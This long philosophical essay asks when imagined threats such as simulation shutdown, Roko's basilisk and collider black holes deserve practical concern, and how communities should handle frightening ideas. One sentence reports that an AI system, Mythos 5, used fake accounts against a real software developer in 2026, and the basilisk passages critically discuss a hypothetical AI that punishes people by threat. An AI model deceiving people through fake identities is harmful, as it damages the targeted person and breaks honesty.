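METR's reviewers were judging existing models that researchers can test. Philosophers often reason about things that nobody can test, such as the perfect psychological twin in the prisoner's dilemma. This is usually harmless, because their conclusions do not depend on whether these things exist. Such reasoning causes trouble when someone takes a case invented to examine a theory and treats it as a prediction.

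### What an imaginary case can prove

According to *Thought experiments* (2005), a paper in *Metaphilosophy*, a person who runs a thought experiment works through a supposed situation and arrives at either a consistent model, which means the scenario is possible, or a contradiction, which means it is not. Even if this is right, neither result shows how likely the scenario is.

A thought experiment can reveal an odd consequence of a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* describes an object resting at the top of a perfectly symmetrical dome. Under Newton's laws, the object can stay there forever, but it can also start to slide at any moment, in any direction, without being pushed. This is surprising because people usually think Newton's laws allow only one outcome from a given starting point, but it gives no reason to think real domes are dangerous.

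A thought experiment can also show that two principles conflict. Suppose a doctor could let one patient die and use the organs to save two others. Someone who believes that doctors should save as many lives as possible, and also that they should never sacrifice a patient, has to give up one belief or allow exceptions to it. The principles conflict even if no doctor has ever considered doing this, but a warning that hospitals are doing it would need evidence about what hospitals do.

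Hansson adds that an example can test a theory only if the theory is meant to cover it. How butterflies fly cannot refute a theory about birds, and a theory of human personal identity need not cover minds copied onto a computer. He also doubts that moral intuitions are reliable in bizarre cases, since people acquired them in ordinary life. Pascal's mugging is a fair test of expected value theory for anyone who thinks the theory holds at every probability, however small, but it gives no reason to think that any actual stranger has magic powers.

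### Doubt in the study and doubt in practice

Philosophers have long noticed that doubts which seem serious during philosophical reflection have little effect on everyday life. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume describes arguing himself into doubting almost everything, then having dinner, playing backgammon and talking with his friends. When he returned to his doubts a few hours later, they seemed "cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous". In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, one character tells a sceptic that the others will learn how sincere he is by watching whether he leaves the party through the door or the window.

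The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce built a theory of inquiry on this difference. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), he describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and belief as a habit that guides their actions. Inquiry needs "a real and living doubt", which phrasing a sentence as a question does not create. Peirce later wrote that such doubt usually comes from a surprise.

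Most people can discuss an imaginary catastrophe without losing sleep, partly because they don't sincerely doubt that they are safe. But sincere people can be wrong about danger. Someone who lies awake because of Roko's basilisk sincerely doubts their safety, although the doubt came from reading an argument and not from anything that happened. Many people who worked with asbestos had no such doubt and were in real danger.

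### How a supposition becomes a forecast

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how people come to treat an imaginary future as a real one. A writer begins with a possible technology ("if we could stop ageing") and moves to a consequence that seems to demand attention now ("then withholding the treatment might be murder"). By the second half of the sentence, the reader has stopped asking whether the technology is likely. In the most extreme version, anyone who doubts that research can conquer ageing is cast as an accomplice to murder.

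A prediction can seem moderate when placed beside a wilder one. Nordmann quotes a 2006 article in *The Guardian* about a future 30 years away in which people live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. The article argued that this was not far-fetched, since it was the most conservative of several scenarios under debate. Nordmann points out that the journalist had not consulted cognitive scientists or medical researchers. He also complains that people confuse what is physically possible with what anyone can build.

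He contrasts this with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the warming was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. Nobody thought the urgent task was to work out an ethics for life under water.

Nordmann's main practical objection is that ethicists have limited attention. Those who worry about machines that read thoughts have less time for deep brain stimulation, in which doctors use implanted electrodes to treat tremors and severe depression. Hansson made the same complaint in 2020 and argued that brain activity is packed into such compact structures that nobody had proposed a credible way to connect a machine to more than a minuscule fraction of it without causing damage. Personality changes, a well-known side effect of brain surgery, also raise good philosophical questions. Some psychiatric patients consider aspects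 of their illness part of who they are, which makes it hard to decide what a treatment should change.

Neither of them wants to ban imaginary cases. Nordmann says philosophers learn a great deal from improbable scenarios, but "do not take them seriously enough to believe them".

Critics reply that neglecting speculation has drawbacks too. Hansson quotes the philosopher Rebecca Roache, who wrote in 2008 that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them is the best course. Ethicists who wait for a technology to arrive may also have nothing to offer researchers while its design is still easy to change. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Grunwald accepts speculation about future technologies as exploratory philosophy but denies that it is ever applied ethics. He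 also wants people who speculate to make clear what kind of knowledge they are claiming.

Grunwald's condition would prevent much of the confusion that Nordmann describes. Nordmann goes further and claims that it is not important to tell better scenarios from worse ones, because people can judge present research by its present aims. This is hard to accept, because anyone deciding how much attention a possible disaster deserves has to compare it with others, and attention is scarce for the reasons he gives.

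### Could an experiment end the universe?

One argument starts from a philosophical hypothesis and ends with advice to physicists. In 2012 Silas Beane and two colleagues proposed a way to test whether the universe is a computer simulation. If it runs on a grid, as many simulations in physics do, the grid might leave traces in the energies of cosmic rays. In 2018, Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, warned that a successful test might be the last thing anyone did. His argument has five premises:

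1. We may be living in an ancestor simulation, which an advanced civilisation runs to study or re-create its own past.
2. If so, it may well be a research simulation, one of a great many that the simulators use to find out how history would have gone under different conditions.
3. If we discovered that we were simulated, our history could depart from anything that would have happened in an unsimulated world, and this would spoil the data.
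4. The simulators might respond by shutting the simulation down, much as programmers today usually stop a faulty program and start again.
5. The end of our universe would be far worse than the knowledge would be good.

Greene concludes that such experiments may do more harm than good in expectation, and that scientists who want to run them must first deal with this risk.

The first premise comes from an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that either nearly all civilisations die out before they can run ancestor simulations, or nearly all those that could run them choose not to, or simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones and we are probably simulated. The argument assumes that a computer could produce conscious minds, and that people who cannot tell which kind of world they are in should think the more common kind more likely. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument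 Reconsidered* that Bostrom puts the probability that we are simulated at around 20 percent. Others think this far too high. Peter Godfrey-Smith, to whom Chalmers (2024) responds, doubts both that human brains can be simulated and that anyone would want to make many humanlike simulations.

Greene compares the experiment to Russian roulette. Someone who points a gun at her head and pulls the trigger to find out whether it is loaded learns little if nothing happens and dies if it fires. Finding no trace of a grid would likewise be weak evidence against a simulation, because simulators could have programmed any observation. Only finding a grid would be informative, and that is the dangerous result.

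The risk can look considerable. Take Bostrom's 20 percent, and suppose that half of all ancestor simulations are for research, that the experiment has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a simulation, and that the simulators would then shut it down one time in ten:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001

A one in 100,000 chance of destroying the universe would be far too high for any experiment. But nobody has data for any of these numbers, and the last is a guess about how unobserved beings behave.

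### Replies to Greene

Greene's critics have attacked the third premise most directly. Greene accepts that people in a simulation would still have hands, and that the discovery would concern what the world is made of, not whether it is real. People would still have to deal with wars, epidemics and a changing climate, so a simulator studying those would lose little from the discovery. Many religious people already believe that someone made the world. A faulty experiment could also convince people in an unsimulated world that they were simulated, so simulators might want to know what happens next.

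The simulators may prefer that we find out that we are simulated, because they might be simulated themselves. If there are three levels, with an unsimulated world at the bottom, and we are equally likely to be in either of the two simulated levels, there is an even chance that our simulators are simulated. If they are, they would have good reason to study how such discoveries happen, and might shut down the simulations in which nobody looks. The danger of not experimenting would then be as credible as the danger of experimenting, so the argument against experimenting would fail Hansson's test of alternative effects.

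Greene anticipates a comparison with Pascal's wager. He replies that his argument involves finite stakes and a specific possibility, and that rival gods are a problem for Pascal only because he appeals to infinite rewards. Greene is right about his own argument but wrong about rival gods, since two opposite risks of equal size and probability cancel out whether the stakes are finite or infinite. He needs some reason to think that simulators are more likely to punish discovery than to welcome it, and the habits of present-day programmers are weak evidence for that.

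Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) objects to the fourth premise. Simulators who watch closely enough to notice the discovery would also know about the experiment years in advance and could fake its result. They would probably have dealt with the same problem in earlier simulations. One reader answered that the simulator might be more like a graduate student who runs thousands of simulations and looks at none of them until the end, but such a simulator would not notice the discovery in time to react. Greene's argument works best for something in between, such as an automatic check that stops any simulation that goes off course, but Greene gives no evidence that one exists.

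*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that simulators could rewind a spoiled simulation and correct it. It ranks awareness of being simulated only fifth among the likely reasons for a shutdown, well below overloading the simulators' computers. If that ranking is right, calling off the cosmic ray experiment would remove only a small part of the danger. Greene also discusses overloading, which he thinks is a reason not to build ancestor simulations of our own.

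*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) offers a more radical reply, that a shutdown would not hurt anyone. It argues that what people should expect to experience next depends on the best explanation of their present state, not on whether a particular computer is still running. If so, destroying a closed simulation would leave the people in it essentially unaffected. This argument is at least as speculative as Greene's, but it means that even someone who is sure that we are simulated could doubt that there is anything to fear.

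### Five marks of a practical danger

Ice sheets, colliders, simulators and vengeful machines have little in common, but people can ask the same five questions about each of them.

One difference is whether anyone can describe how the harm would happen. If someone can, others can check each step and look for ways to interrupt it. Observed harm, as with the sick pigs, can substitute for that explanation at first.

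One test is whether people have gathered evidence for the threat independently of the framework that predicts it. An observation that supports the threat only for those who already accept the framework gives nobody else a reason to accept it. Thermometers and tide gauges, by contrast, give the same readings whether or not the person using them accepts the framework.

One test is whether more than one of the competing theories predicts the harm. If so, nobody has to settle which theory is right before acting. Otherwise, the danger is no more credible than the one theory that predicts it.

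**Would the remedy help if the threat were real?** Fear and sacrifice that make no difference only do harm. But a threat without a remedy can still affect people's plans. Saad (2023) points out in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* that even a tiny constant chance of simulation shutdown each year would greatly reduce the expected value of the distant future. At one in 1,000 a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is less than one in 20,000.

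People cannot tell whether a precaution is worse than the risk without at least a rough idea of its drawbacks, including how hard it would be to end. Hansson gives two examples. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily postponed certain experiments on modified DNA, and they resumed them after a conference the following February agreed on safeguards. In the early 1980s many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, in order to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when Hansson wrote in 2020. These bans made donors scarcer and may have encouraged prejudice.

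| | Ice-sheet collapse | Collider black holes | Simulation shutdown | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Understood in outline | Described, but several steps are doubtful | A guess about simulators' motives | No credible link between human predictions and the machine's choice |
| Independent evidence | Measurements of ice, air and sea | Points to safety: dense stars have survived | None that discovery leads to shutdown | None |
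| Rival frameworks | Models differ mainly on when and how fast | Harmless on the leading theories | Vanishes if simulators welcome discovery or can rewind | Vanishes if the machine reasons causally |
| Remedy | Cutting emissions helps, unless it comes too late | Not running the collider would work | Might make no difference, or make things worse | Obeying gives a machine its motive to threaten |
| Cost of remedy | High, with rough estimates | Lost research; the money is known | Small for one experiment | Unknown, and possibly catastrophic if it hurries AI |

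Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because the first three help people judge whether the threat is credible and the last two whether a particular response makes sense. Closing the collider would certainly have prevented it from making black holes, and accountants could have estimated the cost, but that is no reason to close it if the black holes are not a credible danger. Cancelling the cosmic ray experiment would cost little, which is probably why Greene's advice sounds more reasonable than his evidence warrants.

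### A puzzle that became a danger

A real danger can lack most of these marks when people first think of it. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. For decades it was mainly a puzzle about what it means to think. In *If and Then*, Nordmann quotes the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who complained about far-fetched thought experiments in the philosophy of mind. Urquhart wanted philosophers to distinguish devices that people could physically build from objects that exist only mathematically, and his example of the latter was a machine that succeeds at the imitation game.

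Anyone who applied the five marks in 2007 to the fear that such machines would deceive people would probably have set it aside. Nobody could say how to build one, the chatbots of the day were unconvincing, and it was unclear what a remedy would be. Yet by July 2026 Mythos 5 was using fake accounts against a real software developer.

The question about rival frameworks would have been more useful than the others. Philosophers disagreed about whether a machine that won the game would understand anything. The danger did not depend on who was right, because a program can deceive someone whether or not it understands what it writes.

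Nordmann also criticised Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence within 50 years because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann was right that being unable to rule something out does not make it as likely as not. But Bostrom was asking people to consider the possibility, which takes far fewer resources than acting on it. In 2007 a government could reasonably have declined to regulate machines that did not exist while paying a few researchers to report each year on how close anyone was to building them.

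## Should a community suppress, ignore or discuss a frightening idea?

People can report a possible danger only where they are allowed to discuss it. LessWrong banned discussion of Roko's basilisk for about five years, and what followed is useful evidence for any community deciding how to handle a frightening idea.

### What LessWrong did

When Roko posted his argument in July 2010, he mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute had already had terrible nightmares about it. Yudkowsky replied angrily, calling Roko an idiot and telling readers not to think about distant blackmailers in detail, because only that could give a blackmailer a motive to act. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic. According to LessWrong's account, his reasons at the time were that the post might give people nightmares and that it might give superintelligences a motive to punish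 readers who had thought about them closely enough, though he doubted that any reader knew enough for that.

He later explained himself differently on Reddit. Although he rejected Roko's argument, he had feared that someone might find a variant that worked. Since reading about such a threat could not benefit anyone, he wrote, "its probability of being true was irrelevant". He compared the post to the deadly image in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", which vandals paint on walls in the hope that a passer-by will look, and which the heroes try to erase.

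The ban drew attention to the idea. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, that the forum's users believed in the threat. The passage grew into a separate article, which remained the main source on the affair for several years because the ban kept LessWrong's users from answering it on their own site. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate published an article about it, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". LessWrong had lifted the ban by late 2015.

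Nobody knows how many users were afraid. Roko mentioned one frightened person. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes a Slate report that Yudkowsky said several users had had nightmares and come close to breakdown. Gwern, a long-standing user, said that only a few people took the basilisk very seriously, and that outsiders who wrote confidently about its victims did not know any. The anthropologist Beth Singler writes in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* that the post caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, which is compatible with either account. Journalists who described the whole community as terrified relied mainly on the ban, which shows only that a moderator was worried.

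### Was there really nothing to gain?

Yudkowsky's later defence of the ban is stronger than it may sound. If an idea cannot help anyone and might hurt someone, withholding it is the better choice, however small the chance of harm. But this assumes that a ban has no drawbacks and reduces the number of people who see the idea.

Suppose N people would read the idea without a ban and M people would read it with one. Each reader has a probability p of suffering a harm of size h, and the ban has other costs worth k. The ban is worthwhile only if:

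p × h × (N − M) > k

If k is zero and M is smaller than N, the value of p makes no difference, as Yudkowsky said. But if the ban makes the idea famous, M is larger than N and the left side is negative. The ban then does harm at every value of p, and the more dangerous someone thinks the idea is, the more they should regret the ban. Nobody can measure N for the basilisk, but M was probably larger, given the later publicity.

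The ban also kept the people who knew the argument best from correcting mistakes about it, and many outsiders came to believe that the forum's users had accepted the argument. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger argues that Yudkowsky's response was wrong whether or not the argument could be repaired. If someone might have repaired it, he should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If nobody could, a long ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports that Yudkowsky later called the removal "a huge mistake".

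The claim that the idea had no possible benefit is also doubtful. If Roko had been right about the design he was criticising, the people working on it would have badly needed to know. Yudkowsky replied that the design was a red herring and that he was worried about the whole class of similar threats. But his fear of an unknown variant comes close to an argument from mere possibility. It is equally possible that people could protect themselves against such a variant only by understanding it.

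Roko published his argument even though he thought it might work and that it put readers at risk. Yudkowsky could fairly object to that whether or not the argument was sound. Readers' nightmares were also a good reason to act, since a false idea can cause real distress. But they did not justify banning replies along with the post. A moderator could have moved the post behind a warning and left the objections where frightened readers would find them.

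### What counts as an information hazard

Yudkowsky called the basilisk a potential information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom deliberately excludes harm from false information, so if Roko's argument is unsound, it is not an information hazard in his sense, however badly it frightens people. Many people now use the term more loosely. The AI Alignment Forum's definition keeps the word "true", but its examples include an idea that causes great mental harm.

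Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can do harm. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because someone could use it to make the virus. An idea hazard can do harm without such details. Before 1945, just knowing that a fission bomb was possible would have helped a capable physicist build one. An attention hazard can arise when someone points out which public information is most dangerous. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in 1999 that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

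A vivid account of an event can also do harm by setting off a state of mind that a dry account would not. Bostrom calls this an evocation hazard, and it is probably the category closest to what happened with the basilisk. Calling the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time gave readers a reason to expect terror without adding anything to the argument.

Bostrom advises that "in many cases, the best response is no response". The benefits of information are often so much greater than its dangers that people should carry on as if there were no hazard. For cases that do need a response, he lists milder measures than a ban, such as investing less in a line of research or choosing a better format. If the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, the remedy may be to publish more. He also warns that secrecy often serves the interests of those who keep the secrets. Trying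 to conceal an idea can also alert an adversary to its value. *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom considers rather dull, became a bestseller because the British government tried to ban it.

### Does suppression backfire?

Trying to suppress information can draw more attention to it, which people often call the Streisand effect. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her house. Before the lawsuit, people had downloaded the picture six times, and two of those downloads were by her lawyers. In the following month, more than 420,000 people visited the website that hosted it.

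Such stories are a biased sample. A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that if censorship worked 99 times out of 100, people would still hear only about the failure. He said that a program on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anybody noticed.

There is better evidence from China, which suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In a sample of more than 400,000 posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the average number of daily users fell by nearly half, from 6,368 to 3,376. The remaining users needed software that routes a connection through another country. One such program, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. The same software gave access to other blocked sites, including Twitter, where sign-ups from mainland China rose by more than 600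 percent that day. Most of the new Twitter users followed entertainers or athletes, but within a couple of days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as existing users did.

The block thus reduced access to its target but increased access to other things the government wanted to hide. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that a crisis can have a similar effect without any new ban. People who followed the news more closely during the pandemic also came across unrelated political information.

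Censorship can also work because people are not curious enough to get around it. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software to reach blocked sites. Nearly half never used it, and hardly any of the others read foreign news until the researchers encouraged them to.

Reddit's 2015 closure of two forums devoted to abusing fat people and Black people is closer to LessWrong's situation. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues compared the forums' members with similar users of other forums, using more than 100 million posts and comments. An unusually large number of the members left Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80 percent less hate speech, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. The researchers did not follow people who left for other websites.

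None of these cases matches the basilisk exactly. Reddit was trying to stop a kind of behaviour, and deleting an insult does not make people curious about it, whereas LessWrong was trying to hide an argument. A ban is most likely to work when few people have seen the material, moderators remove it without comment, and copies are hard to find. By the time Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, acted, many users had already read the argument, he had just told them in capital letters that it was dangerous, and anyone could find it on another site.

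Changing how people present a frightening subject may work better than hiding it. In 1987, after sensational reports of suicides on the Vienna underground, Austrian specialists asked newspapers to keep reports of such deaths brief and free of dramatic detail. The papers largely complied, and the number of suicides and attempts on the underground fell by more than 80 percent within half a year. This was one city and the numbers were small, so chance or other causes may explain part of the fall.

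### Why people fear what they think is unlikely

A community that discusses a frightening idea may not calm people by telling them the threat is unlikely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave one explanation in a 2002 article, *Probability Neglect*. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, he argued, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.

He drew on experiments that the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. In one, they asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

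| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The second chance is 99 times as large as the first. People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the second as the first when they risked losing money, but less than one and a half times as much when they risked a shock.

Later work gives reasons for caution. In another of the 2001 experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most took the money when either prize was certain, but most took the kiss when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting what they chose. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated 28 psychology experiments around the world, did not reproduce this result in 2018. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov had argued in 2010 that emotion might not be the main cause of people's weak response to probability. People can easily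 work out 1 percent of $20 but not 1 percent of a shock, and the three researchers found the same weak response when outcomes were neither monetary nor especially emotional.

Either explanation would apply to the basilisk, since torture by a machine is both horrifying and impossible to put a dollar value on. If the shock answers are a guide, people will pay most of what they would pay to avoid a certain harm just to eliminate a 1 percent chance of it. That would explain why some worried LessWrong users are unmoved by an argument that the threat is extremely improbable and keep asking for one that rules it out.

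Sunstein observed that discussing a small risk can increase concern, even when the discussion consists mostly of credible assurances. He suggested that changing the subject and letting time pass might work better. This is a reasonable way to deal with a baseless fear, but an official could also use it to avoid questions about a real danger.

### What helps someone who is afraid

Doctors often have to tell worried people that nothing is wrong, and research on health anxiety has examined whether this reassures them. Mike Lucock and colleagues followed patients after doctors looked inside their stomachs and found no serious illness. The patients' worry fell immediately after they were told, but among those most anxious about their health, it began to return within a day and was still there a year later. Alexandra Rolfe and Christopher Burton reviewed 14 randomised trials, with 3,828 patients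 in all, of medical tests for people unlikely to be seriously ill. In the three trials that measured worry about illness, the tests made no clear difference to it.

Reassurance can even keep a fear going, because the person learns that asking brings brief relief and asks again when the next doubt appears. Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder often use exposure and response prevention, in which a patient faces the feared thought and practises not checking or asking for reassurance. In a 2005 trial with 122 adults, Edna Foa and colleagues found that 62 percent of those assigned to this treatment improved substantially, against 8 percent given a placebo. Many people who worry about the basilisk do not have this disorder, but some describe a similar cycle of doubt and reassurance.

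Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month a new user arrives who is afraid of the basilisk or something like it. When others explain why the threat fails, the newcomer raises a special case that the explanation did not cover. Raemon came to think that no amount of explanation would satisfy such a person. He advises them to sleep, exercise, see friends and find something else interesting to think about. Someone who needs to talk it through can ask a friend for one or two conversations, with the stated aim of being able to move on. He also suggests seeing a therapist, and a commenter adds that the therapist does not have to understand the decision theory.

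These suggestions fit the clinical findings, but Raemon calls them first guesses and says he has never watched anyone recover from the fear. He would bet that depression or anxiety in need of treatment contributes to more than 30 percent of cases lasting over a month. He also knows about a hundred people who take the underlying decision theory seriously and are not worried.

Raemon's page may make one mistake. It argues that people should stop thinking about such threats because doing so is either dangerous or a waste of time. The logic is sound, but a frightened reader may notice only the danger. One reader who had worried for about ten months commented that his main fear was having already thought about the subject in too much detail. A part of the page meant to comfort people made the idea seem scarier to him. Yudkowsky's statement that he knows of further objections but will not reveal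 them has a similar drawback, because a worried person cannot tell whether he is being careful or has something to hide.

In a later thread, a user who was losing sleep over the basilisk said they did not want to debate whether it was real and asked how others had stopped worrying. Most replies gave arguments against the basilisk. One commenter answered the question, saying that people can make peace with an idea without answering every possible objection.

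Fear can do the same damage when the threat is more credible. A student who had come to believe emotionally, as well as intellectually, that AI might cause a catastrophe described being depressed, thinking less clearly and expecting lower degree marks. The student had also examined their beliefs more closely as a result, and mentioned a history of obsessive rumination. A therapist can help someone in this position with their distress without taking a view on how real the danger is.

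### The Zizians

Some journalists have connected the basilisk with the Zizians, a small group named after the blogger Ziz LaSota. US prosecutors have charged several people linked to the group with murder. The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

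This is good evidence that the idea once mattered to her, but not that it caused any killing. Her version was also very different from Roko's, in which the machine punishes people who do too little to save the world. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, pointed the newspaper to a broader belief, that AI will bring either utopia or death to everyone. She thought this belief already went some way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Showing that the basilisk contributed to violence would require evidence about the motives of the people accused, and an explanation of why so many others have read about it and hurt nobody.

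### Four policies compared

A community can ban a frightening idea, say nothing about it, refute it in open debate, or maintain a single explanation and refer worried people to it and to sources of support. The best choice depends on whether the threat is real. If it is, the choice also depends on whether knowing about the threat helps people prevent the harm, as with an asteroid, or cause it, as with instructions for making a virus.

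| Policy | Threat is false | Threat is real and knowledge helps | Threat is real and knowledge harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Suggests danger and hides the objections | Delays protection | Helps if early, quiet and nearly complete |
| Silence | Lets the idea fade, but leaves frightened people alone | Delays protection | Slows the spread |
| Open refutation | Exposes errors, but spreads the idea and can feed worry | May reveal that the threat is real | Spreads the harm, and may help someone to repair a flawed plan |
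| Standing explanation with support | Helps people who are already looking | Works if someone keeps it up to date | Safe only without the harmful details |

Staying silent about a false threat is a good choice while hardly anyone has heard of it. It would have been a good choice for Roko's basilisk in July 2010, if Yudkowsky had quietly removed the post and written to Roko privately. Once an idea is famous, silence leaves the least careful people to explain it, as happened during the years when Yudkowsky banned discussion of the basilisk.

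Openly trying to refute a frightening idea is the best way to find out whether the threat is real, so a community should not give this up entirely. But the people who can test the argument are seldom the ones it frightens most. A forum can keep a place for technical criticism without reopening the debate for every newcomer.

For a notorious threat that is probably false, the best option overall is a permanent page explaining the threat. The page should state the main objections briefly, without hinting at secret ones, and should not tell readers that their own thoughts may endanger them. Moderators can then link to it, answer a sincere question once, and encourage someone who keeps asking to talk to a friend or a doctor. The page should also say whom to contact with new evidence, in case the community is wrong.

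A community should treat instructions for making a dangerous virus differently, because they work whether or not the reader believes them. Some secrecy is justified, but it should cover the details that would help an attacker, not the existence of the risk. Someone who discovers such a danger should report it privately to people able to reduce it before publishing a warning, because information is much easier to release later than to take back.

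## Who should judge a disputed threat, and what should be done meanwhile?

Whoever receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it, and what to do until they know. Scientists have faced this problem with three threats whose premises were disputed by competent people. In 1974 biologists feared that recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species, might create new diseases. In 2008 critics of the Large Hadron Collider feared it might create black holes. Since 2024 biologists have warned about mirror life, organisms made of mirror images of molecules found in all known life.

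| | Recombinant DNA | Collider black holes | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised it | Researchers who wanted to use the technique | Outside critics, drawing on physicists' theories | 38 scientists |
| Who judged it | Largely the same researchers | Physicists with ties to the project; courts declined | Nobody has the final word yet |
| What happened meanwhile | A voluntary pause on some experiments | Construction went on | Work on mirror molecules goes on |
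| Outcome | No known harm | No sign of harm | Open |

### A pause that researchers asked for

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, about a controversial experiment Berg was proposing. To Berg's surprise, Crick had no comment, as Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Other scientists were worried, because nobody knew whether organisms with foreign genes could endanger public health. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, researchers at a 1973 conference decided to make their concerns public.

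In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second as joining DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. By contrast, the signatories wrote only that linking ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry, should "not be undertaken lightly", according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

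Several of the people who called for the pause stood to lose by it. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered gene cloning, signed the letter. In Europe, Charles Weissmann and Lennart Philipson hoped to use the technique. After hearing about the letter before it appeared, they and ten others urged the European Molecular Biology Organization to consider safety recommendations and special laboratories for risky work, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes. A warning deserves more weight when it comes from people who would rather be doing the experiments, although they can still be wrong.

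The pause lasted about seven months. Three working groups assessed the hazards of plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from complex organisms, and in February 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They concluded that they could manage the dangers, agreed on safeguards and lifted part of the ban.

Twenty years later, Berg and the biologist Maxine Singer looked back on millions of experiments and found no documented hazard to public health. Biologists had also learned that genes move between species in nature, which removed much of the reason for the original fear. These findings don't make the pause a mistake, because nobody had them in 1974 and the delay was short. The safety record also doesn't show how much the safeguards helped, since nobody ran the early experiments without them for comparison.

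Laws proved harder to end than the pause that Berg and his colleagues had requested by letter. Their letter also called for a meeting to reconsider the danger. In 2000 the European Commission said that officials should review precautionary measures regularly and keep them only while the science was incomplete. But the European Union did not make its rules depend on the results of such reviews, and two decades later its rules on genetically modified organisms still rested on the uncertainties of the 1970s.

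The weakness of Asilomar was that the same small community raised the question, answered it and decided when to resume the experiments. The immunologist Niels Jerne, whom Berg's group had invited to help organise the meeting, took no part, for unclear reasons. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent, and Cobb thinks he would have improved the discussion of that threat. People who work with bacteria every day may think first of accidents and overlook deliberate misuse.

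### The collider's safety reviews

Physicists changed their main argument for the collider's safety twice in less than ten years, as Johnson (2009), a law professor, describes in *The Black Hole Case*. In 1999 they said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 theorists showed that the new collider might, if space had extra dimensions. A panel for CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, answered in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate. A year later William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory that black holes evaporate, cast doubt on it. By 2008 CERN was relying mainly on cosmic rays and the survival of dense stars.

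Johnson finds this history unsettling. A kinder reading is that physicists noticed gaps and filled them, and that their final argument relied less on untested theory than the one before it. But the claims became more confident as the 2008 argument passed up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano, who developed it, found "no risk of any significance". CERN's safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee called the group's work "proof".

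Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) wrote the safety group's report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, at the request of CERN's management. They calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy have struck the Earth. The collider's two largest experiments expected about 10¹⁷ collisions each, so the Earth alone has already undergone the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times. Because cosmic ray debris moves so fast, the report also needed evidence from dense stars. Much of that part of the argument relied on eight white dwarfs, and Johnson notes that the data on five of them came from a single 2007 paper.

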